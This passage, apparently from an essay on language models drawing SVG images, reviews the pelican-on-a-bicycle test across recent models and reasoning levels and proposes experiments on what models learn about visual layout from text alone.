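Current models draw far better than the ones in most of these studies. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 his prompt at each of its five reasoning levels. The lowest took 24 seconds and cost 10 cents. The highest took 14 minutes, cost $3.30 and produced the best pelican he had seen from any of Anthropic's models, with its legs on either side of the frame, its feet on the pedals and a wing on the handlebars. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model checked coordinates, for instance to stop the beak from overlapping a helmet and to make the front fork curve the right way.

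Three days later, Willison (2026) reported in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that every pelican by GPT-6 Astra was better than any by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But below its highest reasoning level, Astra still didn't reliably draw the legs on both sides of the frame.

In a side view, the frame hides part of the far leg, and the near leg hides part of the frame. SVG draws later shapes over earlier ones, so the code must draw the far leg, then the frame, then the near leg. A model that draws a whole bicycle and then a whole pelican on top of it produces this fault, because both legs end up on the same side of the frame. We would expect this mistake from a model that combines two familiar drawings, but a model could also have learned where the legs go and still put the shapes in the wrong order. The improvement at higher reasoning levels fits the second explanation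 somewhat better, because extra reasoning adds no new information about cycling. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier models, which generally did worse at placing one object in front of another than at placing objects side by side or one above the other.

By the end of November, models could do much more than draw animals on vehicles. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes models released in the second half of the year as much better at visual design in code than their predecessors. Gemini 4 Neon made Willison a detailed poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. Some of the text didn't fit the shapes around it. He had to send screenshots to get this fixed, because the website he was using doesn't render SVG files and the model couldn't check its own work.

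Willison nevertheless trusts the pelican test less than he used to. In 2025, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other tasks, but by July 2026 the link had weakened. He now finds the test most useful for comparing models from the same family, or one model at different reasoning levels. General SVG training could explain the change, since it would improve a model's drawings more than its other abilities.

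### Which drawings are still informative

When a current commercial model draws a good bicycle, it may have learned the layout from prose, from images, from labelled drawings or from a vision model's scores. Developers rarely publish enough to show which, so the drawing is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. A bad drawing by such a model would be somewhat more informative, because it would show that all these sources together were not enough.

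DeepSeek-R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, yet it did better than GPT-4o on Chen and colleagues' test of composition. A model can therefore draw fairly well without being trained on images. But DeepSeek has not released its training data, which may include labelled drawings and text written by models that process images.

Nedungadi and colleagues tested text-only models with newly invented drawing commands. The best three did nearly as well with these as with SVG, so they can't have been reciting SVG files. Olmo 3 would allow a stricter test, because researchers can search its training data, remove the labelled drawings and train the model again. They would need to test it after next-token prediction and before any reinforcement learning. They could then train one copy on 200,000 labelled drawings and another only on a vision model's scores, and measure how much each adds to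 what the model had already learned from text.
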